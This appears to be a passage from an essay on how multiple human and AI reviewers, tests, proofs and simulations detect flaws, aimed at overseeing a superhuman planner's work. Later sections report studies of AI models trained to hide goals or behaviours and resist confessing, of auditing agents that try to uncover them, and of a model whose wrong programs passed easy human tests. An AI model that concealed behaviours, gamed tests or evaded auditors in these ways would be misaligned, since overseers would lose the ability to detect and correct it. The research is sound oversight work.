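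In each of the 88 inspections, the reviewers first read the code alone and noted suspected defects. They then met the author, went through the code together, and agreed on a list of defects for the author to repair. Some code went to two separate teams, and in some of those cases the second team started only after the author had repaired the defects the first team found.

| Change | Inspections compared | Effect on defects found per line |
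|---|---|---|
| Two reviewers instead of one | 26 and 7 | More |
| Four reviewers instead of two | 13 and 26 | No significant difference |
| Two people in separate sessions instead of one person | 23 and 7 | More |
| Two teams of two instead of one team of two | 19 and 26 | No significant difference |
| Two people in separate sessions instead of together | 23 and 26 | No significant difference |
| Two teams of two instead of one team of four | 19 and 13 | No significant difference |
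| Repairs between the two sessions | 9 and 33 | No clear gain |

Adding a second reviewer was clearly worth it. The project stopped using solo inspections early in 1995 because they found too little, even though they were done in the earlier part of the project, when inspections generally found more. Going from two reviewers to four took significantly more hours and brought no measurable gain.

The quick drop in gains after the second person looks like what the sceptics' mixture predicts. But the mixture also predicts that reviewers will mostly find the same defects, and Porter and colleagues found almost no overlap. In both two-person and four-person inspections, the median share of defects that more than one person found while reading alone was zero.

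The small number of defects explains part of this. A typical inspection found three or four true defects, some of them only at the meeting, so the reviewers had probably found two or three while reading alone. Under either model, two reviewers could easily have found none of the same ones. But with four reviewers, the mixture model implies that about three quarters of the defects they found would be on more than one person's list. The lack of overlap suggests that each reviewer had a low chance of finding any given defect. But in that case four reviewers should have found well over one and a half times as many as two, and they didn't.

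So neither model fits these results well, possibly because of what happened at the meetings. Individual reviewers on larger teams found as many defects as those on smaller ones, but four-person teams dismissed a larger share of the issues their members had raised. Porter and colleagues suspect that some of the dismissed issues were real. If they are right, the extra reviewers did find extra defects, but their teams then dismissed them, which neither model accounts for.

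The other explanation is that the experiment missed a real difference. Its designers' simulation suggested they could detect a gap of 7.5 percentage points in the detection rate, but it assumed 53 to 107 defects per thousand lines, and the inspections found a median of 12. Either the reviewers missed most of the defects, or the code was much cleaner than assumed and the experiment was less sensitive than planned. Nobody knows which, because the researchers had no count of the defects that everyone missed.

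A follow-up analysis attributed about half of the variation in what inspections found to the code and who reviewed it, and only about 3% to how the project organised the inspection. For Shen and colleagues' AI reviewers, the patch similarly mattered far more than the model or its effort setting. Choosing the right second reviewer may therefore matter more than adding a third and a fourth.

### Whether meetings find what individuals missed

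If discussion helps, meetings should uncover flaws that nobody had noticed beforehand. Votta examined this in 1993 using design inspections at AT&T. McCarthy, Porter and colleagues report in *An Experiment to Assess Cost-Benefits of Inspection Meetings and their Alternatives* that only about 5% of the faults he recorded were first found at the meeting. (McCarthy's paper puts the number of inspections at 20, while Porter and colleagues put it at 50.) On these figures, reviewers could have reported nearly all the faults by email in less time.

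Porter and colleagues got a very different figure at Lucent, where the teams found 30% of the defects for the first time at the meeting. Differences in preparation may explain some of the gap. Some AT&T developers told McCarthy and colleagues that they searched for faults before the meeting and used it to report them. Others said they only familiarised themselves with the code beforehand and searched for faults at the meeting. A team that leaves its searching until the meeting will find many defects there even if the discussion contributes nothing.

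The researchers' field notes from the Lucent inspections support this. In inspections where the notes were good enough to tell, only 30% of the faults found at meetings came from a visible discussion. This is a rough measure, since a remark early in a meeting can help someone notice a fault half an hour later. But it suggests that people found many of the faults by looking at the code a second time, which they could have done at their own desks.

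McCarthy and colleagues tested that idea with 21 graduate students in teams of three. The students looked for faults in two specifications, one for a water-level monitor and one for a car's cruise control. Each team had two phases of up to two and a half hours. In some teams, members read alone in the first phase, with or without noting faults, and met in the second. In other teams, members read alone in both phases.

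| First phase | Second phase | Share of known faults the team found |
|---|---|---|
| Read alone without noting faults | Meeting | 19% |
| Search alone | Meeting | 23% |
| Search alone | Search alone again | 46% |

The difference is striking, but it comes from 13 team results, and McCarthy and colleagues present the experiment as a first run. In later trials with 27 professional developers, the second solo search also did better. Across about 3,000 industrial inspections, teams without meetings did as well as teams with them.

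A second reading helped the students a lot, whereas rereading seldom revealed the missing quantity check in Braz and colleagues' experiment. The difference probably arose because those participants had only a short piece of code to read, while the students had 24 or 31 pages containing dozens of faults. Many students had probably not finished searching after the first session, like the slow reviewers in the model of time, who have plenty left to find.

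The comparison also leaves out that meetings are good at separating true defects from other reports. Researchers formed the no-meeting team's result by combining everything its members had found, without anyone deciding which reports were correct. At Lucent, only 13% of the issues that reviewers raised while reading alone turned out to be true defects. Most of the rest were matters of style or mistakes by the reviewer. Someone has to sort these reports, whether in a meeting or some other way.

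Sorting valid objections from mistaken ones could be the harder part of reviewing a superhuman planner's output. A programmer can usually check a colleague's claim that a line of code is wrong, but if one of five reviewers says an economic plan will fail in its twelfth year, the other four may have no way to tell whether she is right. An institution could apply these results by having reviewers first search alone and write down their objections, then meet under a rule that nobody can strike out an objection without recording a reason.

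### Independent and primed second checks

Medicine has used second reviewers for decades. Taylor and Potts (2008), in *Computer aids and human second reading as interventions in screening mammography*, combined 17 studies of breast screening in which two readers examined each mammogram. Where a third reader or a discussion settled disagreements, double reading raised the number of cancers detected by between 2% and 15% and reduced the number of women recalled for further tests by 4% to 8%.

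If two readers are equally good and independent, the second raises the number of cancers found by the same percentage that the first misses. At the miss rates Evans and colleagues measured, that would be 30% at work and 12% in the test session. The 30% figure is too high for ordinary screening, because the planted cases were unusually difficult, while the 12% figure falls inside Taylor and Potts's range. The gain is therefore probably smaller than independence would give, as the sceptics' model predicts, but the evidence doesn't rule out the optimists' model.

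The fall in recalls is more surprising, since two people raise more false alarms than one. It happens because a third reader clears many of the women that only one radiologist wanted to recall. If a clinic instead recalls every woman either reader flags, it finds more cancers but also calls back more healthy women. The effect of a second reader on false alarms therefore depends heavily on how an institution settles disagreements. A third reader can also dismiss a cancer that one reader had correctly spotted, and reviewers at the Lucent meetings may have dismissed real defects in the same way.

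Unlike radiologists, who can read an image without knowing what a colleague thought of it, hospital nurses seldom check each other's work independently. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, had observers follow 298 nurses in a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses of medicine. The observers recorded whether a second nurse checked each dose and whether the first nurse had told the second what to expect, which the researchers call a "primed" check. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared it with the patient's records to identify errors.

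Hospital policy required a second check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses checked 92% of these in primed form and only 36 doses, or 1%, independently. The odds of error were 11% lower for doses that received the required check than for those with an incomplete check or none, but the difference was not statistically significant (the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher). A moderate benefit is therefore still possible, but the checks took a lot of time, over six minutes each on average.

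The policy did not require a second check for the other 1,577 doses, but nurses chose to do one for 416 of them. The odds of error were 29% lower for those 416 doses, a significant difference. People may check more carefully when they have decided a check is worthwhile. Nurses who ask for an optional check may also be more careful in general, which would lower their error rate even if the check did nothing.

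Thirty-six doses are far too few to measure how well independent checks work. The study does show that an organisation can have a rule requiring two people, near-perfect compliance, and almost no independent checking. An analyst following the nuclear handbook would expect little from such a check, because the two nurses work side by side, have similar training and start from the same statement of the dose. Both models of detection assume that reviewers look separately, so neither describes a primed check. It is more accurate to say that the second person sometimes performs a review and sometimes confirms that one has taken place.

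Plans in a large institution often pass through several people who don't each check them for flaws. If an analyst summarizes a plan for her manager, who adds his approval before sending it to a minister, three people have signed the plan but perhaps only one has looked for flaws. The same problem would arise if all the reviewers began by reading the planner's own explanation of why its plan was sound.

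### Flaws that a whole project tends to miss

An institution can learn something about its reviewers' shared blind spots from flaws that got through review. In *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) studied such flaws in Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system, where developers must review every change. They collected 516 reviews in which someone spotted a security defect and 374 in which reviewers approved a change that introduced one. They gathered the two groups in different ways, so the counts don't give a detection rate, but comparing the groups can show what kinds of defects reviewers miss.

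Reviewers tended to catch defects they could recognise from a few lines, such as a call to an unsafe function or a wrongly calculated amount of memory, and to miss those that required running the code or understanding a much larger part of the program. They often missed failures to validate input, as did Braz and colleagues' participants. If reviewers had missed defects at random, the caught and missed defects would have been of similar kinds. The differences fit the sceptics' view that some flaws are hard to find for nearly everyone who reviews in the usual way.

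Paul and colleagues also found that a defect was more likely to get through if the reviewer had done more reviews, a result they call surprising. This may be because the most active reviewers have the longest queues, or because projects give them the most difficult changes.

Evidence on whether more reviewers help is mixed in this family of projects. In *A security perspective on code review*, di Biase, Bruntink and Bacchelli (2016) found initial evidence that reviews of Chromium, the related web browser, turn up security issues more often when more than two people take part. *An empirical investigation of socio-technical code review metrics and security vulnerabilities* reported that Chromium files reviewed by more developers were more likely to contain vulnerabilities. Reviewers may take less care when many others are looking. But developers also ask more colleagues to review complicated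 or risky code, which would have more vulnerabilities however many people read it. Nobody assigned the reviewers at random, so these results are much weaker evidence than the Lucent experiment.

### A panel of AI models

An institution could use AI systems as some of its additional reviewers. They are cheap and don't confer unless someone arranges it, but they may still share blind spots. Zietsman (2026) tested for this with four coding assistants: Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini, and Amazon Q, which ran on a version of Claude.

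He gave them five short programs, each with one planted bug that only someone who knew the rules of a particular industry would recognise. Each assistant reviewed each program five times, without a specification of what it was supposed to do. The table shows how many times out of five each assistant found each bug.

| Planted bug | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve fuel times for jets and piston aircraft swapped | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
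| Wrong boundary for the energy industry's "gas day" | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Code for an external cause of injury accepted as a main diagnosis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Digits of a ship's identification number weighted in the wrong order | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Error in calculating an electricity bill | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The assistants found the bug in 57 of the 100 reviews. If every bug had been equally hard and the assistants independent, all four would have missed a given bug about 3% of the time. But all four missed the diagnosis bug on every attempt. Together they found four of the five bugs, and Gemini found all four of those alone. The other three assistants together found three bugs, no more than Claude found alone.

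Asking the same assistant again was even less useful. In 19 of the 20 combinations of assistant and bug, the five attempts either all succeeded or all failed. The only exception was Amazon Q on the gas day. Shen and colleagues' repeat reviews were just as consistent. These results fit an extreme form of the mixture model, in which each flaw is either easy or impossible for a given reviewer. Repeating the review with the same reviewer can't help in such a case, but a different reviewer can if she happens to know the missing rule.

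The fuel bug also shows how a panel can discard a correct finding. Gemini found the bug on all five attempts, but Claude stated on each attempt that the swapped times were the correct international rule. An institution that rejected a program only when most of the panel objected would have approved this one, three votes to one. A person who didn't know the rule and read all four reviews might well have sided with the majority.

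Zietsman calls his results directional, and five bugs can't support more than that. He chose them to test his own hypothesis that AI reviewers fail together, so they are probably much harder for models than ordinary bugs. In an earlier round with five textbook mistakes, Claude found every one on every attempt. Amazon Q found the gas-day bug on all five attempts until he removed an unused line that hinted at the answer. Newer models may know some of these rules, but models without access to an organisation's unpublished policy still couldn't know a rule that exists only there, however many of them reviewed the work.

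### Pooling the findings of many agents

More copies of one AI system help when their attempts vary. In 2025 Anthropic described an AI agent that investigates other models for hidden problems. The agent can talk to the model, search its training data and use tools that examine its internal workings. In one test, researchers had trained a model to pursue a goal and keep it secret, and the agent had to work out the goal.

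A single agent succeeded 13% of the time. It often got stuck on an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings in a further round of investigation, the success rate rose to 42%.

This test had only one hidden goal, so differences in difficulty between flaws don't matter here. The agents made separate attempts from the same starting state, which is about as close to independence as reviewers get. The optimists' formula should therefore give the chance that at least one agent finds the goal. If each agent has a 13% chance, four agents would have a 43% chance between them, ten would have 75% and twenty would have 94%.

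The pooled result is roughly what four independent agents should achieve. If "many" means more than four, as it presumably does, some agent probably found the right answer in many of the failed runs, but the pooling did not separate it from the wrong ones. The same loss may have occurred in the Lucent meetings. The comparison with independent agents is inexact because agents in the pooled version could build on earlier findings. Anthropic also cautions that it used this test case while developing the agent, so the agent may do worse on unfamiliar problems.

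Anthropic designed a second agent to search broadly rather than deeply. It held hundreds of conversations in parallel with models in which researchers had implanted ten different bad behaviours, and it uncovered seven of them. Some behaviours were evidently much harder for this agent to find than others, which fits the mixture better than the equal-difficulty model. The agent also produced many transcripts that might be worrying, and a person had to read them to decide which ones were.

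## What testing, simulation and other tools add

A tool can expose flaws that readers miss, including ones like the last 20 in the sceptics' mixture, which no number of readers could find. In Braz and colleagues' experiment, most people overlooked a missing quantity check. A test harness is software that runs a program on many prepared inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. If one of the inputs was an order for minus five days of holiday and the expected output was a refusal, the harness would expose the missing check every time, however tidy the code looked and however many colleagues had approved it.

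But somebody has to decide that the program should refuse a negative order. That decision belongs in a specification, a statement of what the work is supposed to do. Without one, a harness can show that the program pays the employee for a negative order, but not that this is wrong. Crashes are a partial exception, because nearly everyone agrees that a program shouldn't crash, so a tool can look for crashes without a specification.

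### Tests that are too easy to pass

The students in Wen and colleagues' programming task could test the programs but did not test them thoroughly. In a pilot study, they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, compared with 34 in the benchmark, and avoided complicated inputs such as large numbers.

Before the disputed training, a wrong program typically failed the first test a student wrote. After it, some wrong programs passed all three to five of a student's tests. One program from the trained model passed every test the students wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests for that problem. If the students' tests had been a random sample of the benchmark's, that program would have had only about a 2% chance of passing three. The students evidently tested a narrow and easy range of inputs, much the same range that the training had rewarded.

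The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate parts, so the students relied more on their tests. They wrote slightly more tests for these programs, and more varied ones, but still approved more wrong programs than before.

People probably write simple tests because they have to work out the right answer to each one. A student can sort four numbers in her head but not four thousand. An institution could spend a week preparing difficult inputs and their answers, and Li and colleagues' experience with AlphaCode suggests this would help a great deal.

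Zietsman compared AI reviewers with tests written from a specification. For each planted bug, he had a few runnable examples of what the program should do. These caught every bug in all three rounds of his experiment, including the one about medical diagnoses that his whole panel of AI models missed. Zietsman says the comparison was unfair, because whoever wrote the examples already knew where the bugs were.

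A mistake Zietsman made in the second round is more informative. The comments in the code originally stated the industry rule that the code broke, so the AI reviewer could find the bug by comparing the two. Zietsman replaced them with neutral comments and ran the reviews again. Claude missed one of the five bugs, a wrong method of estimating interest rates, on all five attempts. Each time it raised a different, plausible concern and declared the code correct. A written rule can therefore help a reader as much as it helps a harness, but someone who knows the rule has to write it down.

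People could easily specify some requirements for a superhuman planner's proposal, such as a spending limit or a minimum supply of drinking water, but they could not list every bad effect they would object to if they saw it coming.

### How little different methods overlap

Institutions rarely depend on one tool, with good reason. In *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022) applied four methods to OpenMRS, a medical-records system with almost four million lines of code. In two of them, people attacked the running system, either by following 131 planned test cases or by exploring it freely. The other two used automated tools, one to attack the running system and one to scan the code for suspicious patterns.

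| Method | Vulnerabilities found | Of these, more severe | Found by no other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned manual attacks | 37 | 32 | 11 |
| Exploratory manual attacks | 185 | 165 | 157 |
| Automated attacks | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Automated scanning of the code | 823 | 142 | 822 |

Together, the four methods found 1,033 different vulnerabilities. Only 30 of these, about 3%, were found by more than one method, and only one by all four.

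The low overlap is much better explained by the methods catching different kinds of flaws than by each catching a small random share of a very large number. Exploratory attacks and code scanning had one vulnerability in common. If both had drawn at random from the same pool, that would imply a pool of about 150,000 vulnerabilities, which is hard to believe. The methods also differed in the types of flaws they found. Exploratory attacks found 119 of the 150 severe "injection" flaws, the family that includes SQL injection, while planned attacks did best on faults in how the system identifies its users. Some of the low overlap may come from how the reports were matched. A scanner points to a place in the code and a tester points to a page where an attack works, so two reports of the same flaw can look unrelated.

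These results support optimism about institutions, because adding a different method seems to find far more new flaws than adding a third or fourth reader did at Lucent.

The counts don't show which method is best, because the effort was so unequal. Sixty-two students did the exploratory testing, whereas in an earlier study, a team of six spent 30 hours testing a smaller system this way and found eight vulnerabilities. The counts also can't be turned into detection rates, because nobody knows how many vulnerabilities OpenMRS contained. None of the four methods found any outdated components from other suppliers, a well-known source of security problems, because the researchers had left out the tools that look for them.

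The manual methods also found about as many vulnerabilities per hour of work as the automated ones, or more. Automation still takes labour because people have to check what a scanner reports. One of the attack tools raised 2,537 alerts of a single type, and 2,484 of them were false. An institution could customise the tool to suppress such alerts, but it might also suppress the 53 that pointed to a real problem.

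### Proofs that a computer can check

A test covers only the inputs somebody chose, but a proof can cover all of them. However, people may be unable to check a long proof.

In 1998 the mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which holds that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges. His proof combined about 300 pages of argument with large computer calculations. Twelve referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* spent about four years checking it. They reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not certify all of it, and the journal published it in 2005.

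Motivated specialists worked on this review for years, which is close to the best an institution can do. The review did not lead to a false approval, because the theorem turned out to be true. But the referees gave up before they had finished checking, and another month would not have let them finish.

Hales then started a project to rewrite the proof for proof checkers, which are programs that accept a step only if it follows from earlier steps by fixed logical rules. The project involved over twenty people and took more than a decade, finishing in 2014. During that time, Hales and five colleagues published a list of corrections to the original, none of which invalidated the proof. The core of one of the checkers they used is only a few hundred lines long, so people can inspect it far more thoroughly than they could inspect the proof.

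AI systems have made this kind of checking much easier, but they have also produced more work that needs it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, which had attempted about 4,000 problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI accepts that some of the results without a machine-checked proof could contain problems, and nobody had independently verified the company's claims.

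A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others. These 17 are about 2% of the collection, but a day is too short to treat that as the error rate. A proof checker would catch a wrong sign, which a tired reader can easily miss. OpenAI's model had produced a Lean proof for every result in an earlier, much smaller release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. For now, human readers must check most of the main results in the larger collection.

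Even with a perfect proof checker, people still have to decide whether the statement it checked is the right one. If a company wants a program that sorts a list but specifies only that the output must be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets the specification, and a checker would rightly accept a proof of that. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same numbers as the input. Readers of Hales's machine-checked proof likewise have to confirm that the formal definitions of a packing and its density mean what mathematicians mean by them, but that requires carefully reading a page or so instead of hundreds.

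A formal proof also does not show that a result is new or interesting. The mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the release say that people still need to understand machine-made arguments and check them collectively, according to Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026).

Parts of a superhuman planner's proposal might suit formal proof. A checker could verify that a railway timetable never puts two trains on the same stretch of track at the same time. But a proof about the wider world depends on its premises. A proof that a dam will withstand any flood up to a certain height doesn't show that it will withstand a higher one. There is also no accepted formal definition of what it means for an economic plan to leave people better off.

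### AI reviewers that use tools

Unlike proof checkers and scanners, which apply fixed rules, an AI reviewer can choose what to examine, run the program, and change its approach based on what it finds. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) describes what Anthropic's researchers found with a new model that worked this way.

One discovery was a 27-year-old flaw, now patched, in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, software that many large video services depend on. Developers had tested FFmpeg heavily by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes. Carlini and colleagues say that every fuzzing tool and human reviewer had missed the FFmpeg flaw, but they don't say this about the OpenBSD flaw.

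The flaws survived more than a decade of scrutiny by many readers with plenty of tools, as sceptics would predict, but a new method then found them fairly cheaply, as optimists would predict. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000.

The researchers had each copy of the model concentrate on a different file so that the copies would not keep finding the same flaw. They also concentrated on a class of error that other software can confirm automatically, so they had an agreed definition of what counts as wrong. Judging how serious a flaw is takes more discretion, but professional contractors who reviewed 198 of the reports chose exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases.

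This is a company's account of its own product, and over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched when it was published, so outsiders could check very little of it. The FFmpeg flaw was not critical and would probably have been difficult to exploit. Most importantly, nobody knows how many flaws the model missed, so while the findings show that long review with tools had left serious flaws behind, they do not show that few remain.

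Research papers resemble plans more than operating systems do, because fewer of their flaws can be tested for automatically. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The papers' original referees wrote some of the criticisms, and three AI models wrote the rest. The models could open the supplementary files, run code and search the web.

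About three quarters of the papers came with code, and the scientists repeatedly praised the AI reviewers for reading it. In one case, an AI reviewer found that a paper's central formula and its code left it unclear which version of the method the researchers had used. No other reviewer of that paper had checked this. The scientist rating the reviews was impressed and said they did not regularly read code because it takes so long. Some referees surely do read the code, but here a tool made a tedious check easy enough to get done. Such checks may be a large part of what AI reviewers can add to an institution.

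The models' criticisms were correct 82% to 86% of the time, compared with 92% for the best human referee on each paper, but their correct criticisms tended to be more important than the referee's. About a quarter of the AI criticisms had no counterpart in the human reviews, and most of those were correct. As with OpenMRS, these figures don't give a detection rate.

When Kim and colleagues paired a criticism from one AI reviewer with one from another, the two made the same point 21% of the time, compared with about 3% for pairs from two human referees. Part of this gap arises because the AI reviews contained about four criticisms each and the human ones about nine, and longer lists produce more pairs that can't match. After a rough adjustment for length, the AI reviewers still repeated each other about three times as often as the referees did. This adds to the evidence from Zietsman's panel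 that a team of several AI models is less varied than a team of several people.

Some of the models' errors were reading errors. In 37 comments, the scientists noted that a model had criticized a paper for leaving out something that was there.

### When a reviewer cannot use the tool

An institution that owns a good tool may get nothing from it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AuditBench*, using an AI agent that audits other models, like the one Anthropic described in 2025. They trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and not to admit it. The agent could always chat with the model it was investigating. The researchers then added one tool at a time and gave the agent 16 attempts at each model. An attempt succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

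| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue a piece of raw text, with the agent writing the text | About 35% |
| The same, with a second AI model supplying many varied texts | 58.0% |
| Summaries of conversations that another auditing program had held with the model | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

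Having a model continue raw text can reveal things that it conceals when it answers as an assistant. But the agent gained nothing from this tool until another model had tried it out in many ways. On its own, the agent never used the tool in two thirds of the runs where it was available.

Two of the tools made the agent less successful. Models altered to be more honest often reported faults they did not have, and the agent wasted effort on these false leads. When the agent had summaries of another program's conversations, it asked far fewer questions of its own. People can do the same if a report from an impressive tool leads them to think someone has already looked.

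The gains also depended on how well the models hid their behaviour. The best tool raised the success rate above 80% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. On the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and received stronger training against confessing, no tool added more than about two percentage points, and nine of the twelve did worse than chat alone. When reviewing a superhuman planner, a tool that worked on flaws people planted may therefore do little against flaws that training has made hard to find.

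Sheshadri and colleagues used one of Anthropic's smaller models as the agent, and expect more capable agents to need less help with their tools. Properly trained people might also do better. But the evidence supports testing the reviewer and the tool together, because the tool's performance on its own poorly predicted how well the agent did with it.

### Trying a plan out in a simulation

Much of what could go wrong with a plan arises from how its parts interact with each other and with the world, and doesn't appear in the plan's text or code. An institution can look for these problems by simulating the plan before anyone carries it out. For example, a reader may approve a train timetable because each train's schedule is sensible, but a simulation may show that a ten-minute delay at one junction would stop the whole network by evening.

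A simulation can also reveal rare failures through repetition. Suppose a plan fails in 1% of possible futures. The chance of seeing no failure is 37% in a hundred simulated futures and less than 1% in five hundred. Repetition helps only if the model includes whatever causes the failure. If there is a 10% chance that the model leaves the cause out, the chance of seeing no failure in five hundred runs is about 11%, and another million runs could not bring it below 10%, because every run shares the model's errors, much as extra reviewers can share a blind spot.

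In August 1991, the concrete base of the Sleipner A gas platform sank in a Norwegian fjord during construction. The designers had used a computer model to calculate the forces in its walls. The model divided part of the structure too coarsely and underestimated the shear stress there by 47%, so the designers made some walls too weak. After the accident, a more careful calculation of the same kind predicted failure at a depth of 62 metres, close to the 65 metres at which the base had failed. The method could have caught the flaw, but the first results had looked reasonable and the designers had acted on them.

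If a superhuman planner can use the institution's simulator while drawing up its plan, it may settle on one that succeeds only because of an error in the simulator. Wen and colleagues' model did something similar when it produced programs that passed simple tests but failed the rest. An institution could guard against this by keeping a second simulator, or a set of difficult tests, that the planner never sees. The second simulator would need builders who do not make the same assumptions about the world as the first simulator's builders, and they may be hard to find for a new kind of plan.

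The best protection against errors in a model is to compare its predictions with what happened. One of the papers in Kim and colleagues' study projected future air pollution in China using climate models, which tend to underestimate fine particles in heavily polluted regions. The paper adjusted the models' output to match measurements from 2012 to 2017, but an AI reviewer missed the passage explaining this and accused the paper of ignoring the problem. The adjustment was possible because years of pollution measurements existed. An institution planning to change an economy in ways nobody has tried has no such measurements until the plan is under way.

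## What reviewers learn from feedback

A review experiment usually ends before its reviewers can learn from feedback. A standing institution judges similar work for years and can find out which of its approvals were mistakes. Optimists can therefore argue that an experiment measures only reviewers' initial detection rate, and that an institution's rate will rise over time. But people can do a job for decades without getting better at it.

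### When experience produces skill

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Kahneman and Klein asked when experience makes a professional's judgement trustworthy. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, and Klein had studied the skill of people such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. They set two conditions. The signs people can observe must be reliably linked to what happens later, and people must have the chance to learn those links through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Without both, experience can make people confident without making them accurate.

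They were writing about intuition, but much of review is deliberate checking. A reviewer can add up a budget correctly without having learned from a bad one. However, no reviewer can check everything in a long plan, so her intuition about what looks wrong determines where she checks.

The conditions apply very differently to three kinds of review.

| Work under review | How regular it is | When a false approval shows | How clear the evidence is |
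|---|---|---|---|
| Software | High for common bugs | At once for some crashes, after years for some security flaws | Usually clear once someone reproduces the fault |
| Screening mammograms | Fairly high | Often months or years later | Usually clear after a biopsy |
| One-off strategic plans | Low | Often years later | Often disputed, because nobody sees how the alternatives would have gone |

Software reviewers get the quickest feedback on the flaws that are easiest to notice. The flaw in OpenBSD went undiscovered for 27 years, so the people who could have learned from it had probably moved on to other work. A bug report may also go to the person repairing the code and never reach the person who approved it. Paul and colleagues found that security defects were more likely to get past reviewers who had done more reviews. Lack of feedback could be one reason, though heavier workloads could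 also explain it.

Screening services have to work hard to give radiologists useful feedback. Radiologists interviewed for *Social networks and expertise development for Australian breast radiologists* described receiving all biopsy results every month and a personal report every three months that includes the cancers they missed. New radiologists must read 2,000 mammograms alongside the normal process before they can report on their own. Because two people read each mammogram, a radiologist can learn quickly that a colleague caught a cancer she missed. If both missed it, neither may find out until the woman develops symptoms or returns for her next screening.

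Strategic plans are the worst case for learning from feedback. Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's long study of political forecasts, in which experts predicted distant events no better than untrained newspaper readers. They conclude that the task is impossible because history on that scale is too complex. Some parts of a plan are more regular, such as the cost of laying a kilometre of road, and a review board could become skilled at judging those. Such uneven expertise is common. Auditors, for example, can be good at checking unpaid invoices and much worse at spotting signs of fraud.

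Feedback on plans can also mislead. An institution sees results only for the plans it approves, so it rarely discovers that it rejected a good one. Its approval may itself affect the results. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who believed he could sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. A ministry that rescues its favourite projects with extra money could likewise conclude that it is good at picking projects.

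Kahneman and Klein suggest one method that needs no feedback. In a premortem, a team imagines that its plan has failed disastrously, and each member spends two minutes writing down why. Taking failure as certain is supposed to help people think of more criticisms, and the exercise also gives doubters permission to speak. Kahneman and Klein don't say how many real flaws premortems find. In Braz and colleagues' experiment, telling people that a flaw was certainly there helped much less when the flaw was subtle.

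### Training and feedback at journals

Peer reviewers at scientific journals judge one paper after another, often without learning which errors they missed. Researchers have tried to improve reviewers' work with training and comments from editors.

In the largest trial, run at the *BMJ*, researchers inserted nine major and five minor methodological errors into each of three papers. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that the 607 reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors (29%) in the first paper. One group then attended a day-long workshop, another received self-teaching materials, and a third got no training. Everyone who stayed in the trial received the second paper two to three months later and the third about six months after that. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004)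 reports the results by group.

| Group | Major errors found in second paper, of 9 | Major errors found in third paper, of 9 | Recommended rejecting second paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-taught | 3.14 | 3.37 | 92% |
| Workshop | 2.96 | 3.18 | 84% |
| No training | 2.13 | 2.71 | 76% |

Training helped reviewers find roughly one more major error in the second paper. The gain on the third paper was smaller and no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for first-paper scores and multiple comparisons. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* reports a gain of 0.55 errors (confidence interval 0.20 to 0.90), which matches the third-paper figures. A small lasting benefit therefore seems more likely than none, although Cochrane has low confidence in the estimate. Even the trained reviewers missed nearly two thirds of the major errors.

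Some reviewers may have stopped looking once they found enough to reject a paper, which would make the detection rates too low. But that can't explain the low rates among those who did not recommend rejection. Fewer than 40% of them spotted the biased randomisation in any of the papers, and this was the error reviewers found most often.

Training had a clearer effect on the verdicts. Every paper deserved rejection, but 24% of the untrained reviewers approved the second one, compared with 8% of the self-taught group. A similar gap remained on the third paper. However, the trial included no sound papers, so the self-taught group may simply have become harsher. An institution would need to know how many good plans such reviewers would reject.

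The training gave general instruction on what editors want and how to assess a clinical trial, rather than showing reviewers what they had missed. *Effect of written feedback by editors on quality of reviews* (Callaham, Knopp and Gallagher, 2002) came closer to testing feedback, with two randomised trials at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, where editors routinely rate each review from 1 to 5. In the first trial, reviewers with low ratings received brief written feedback, and their ratings fell by an average of 0.13 points, while the comparison group's rose by 0.16. In the second, average reviewers received longer and more supportive feedback. Their ratings rose by 0.06, and the comparison group's by 0.12.

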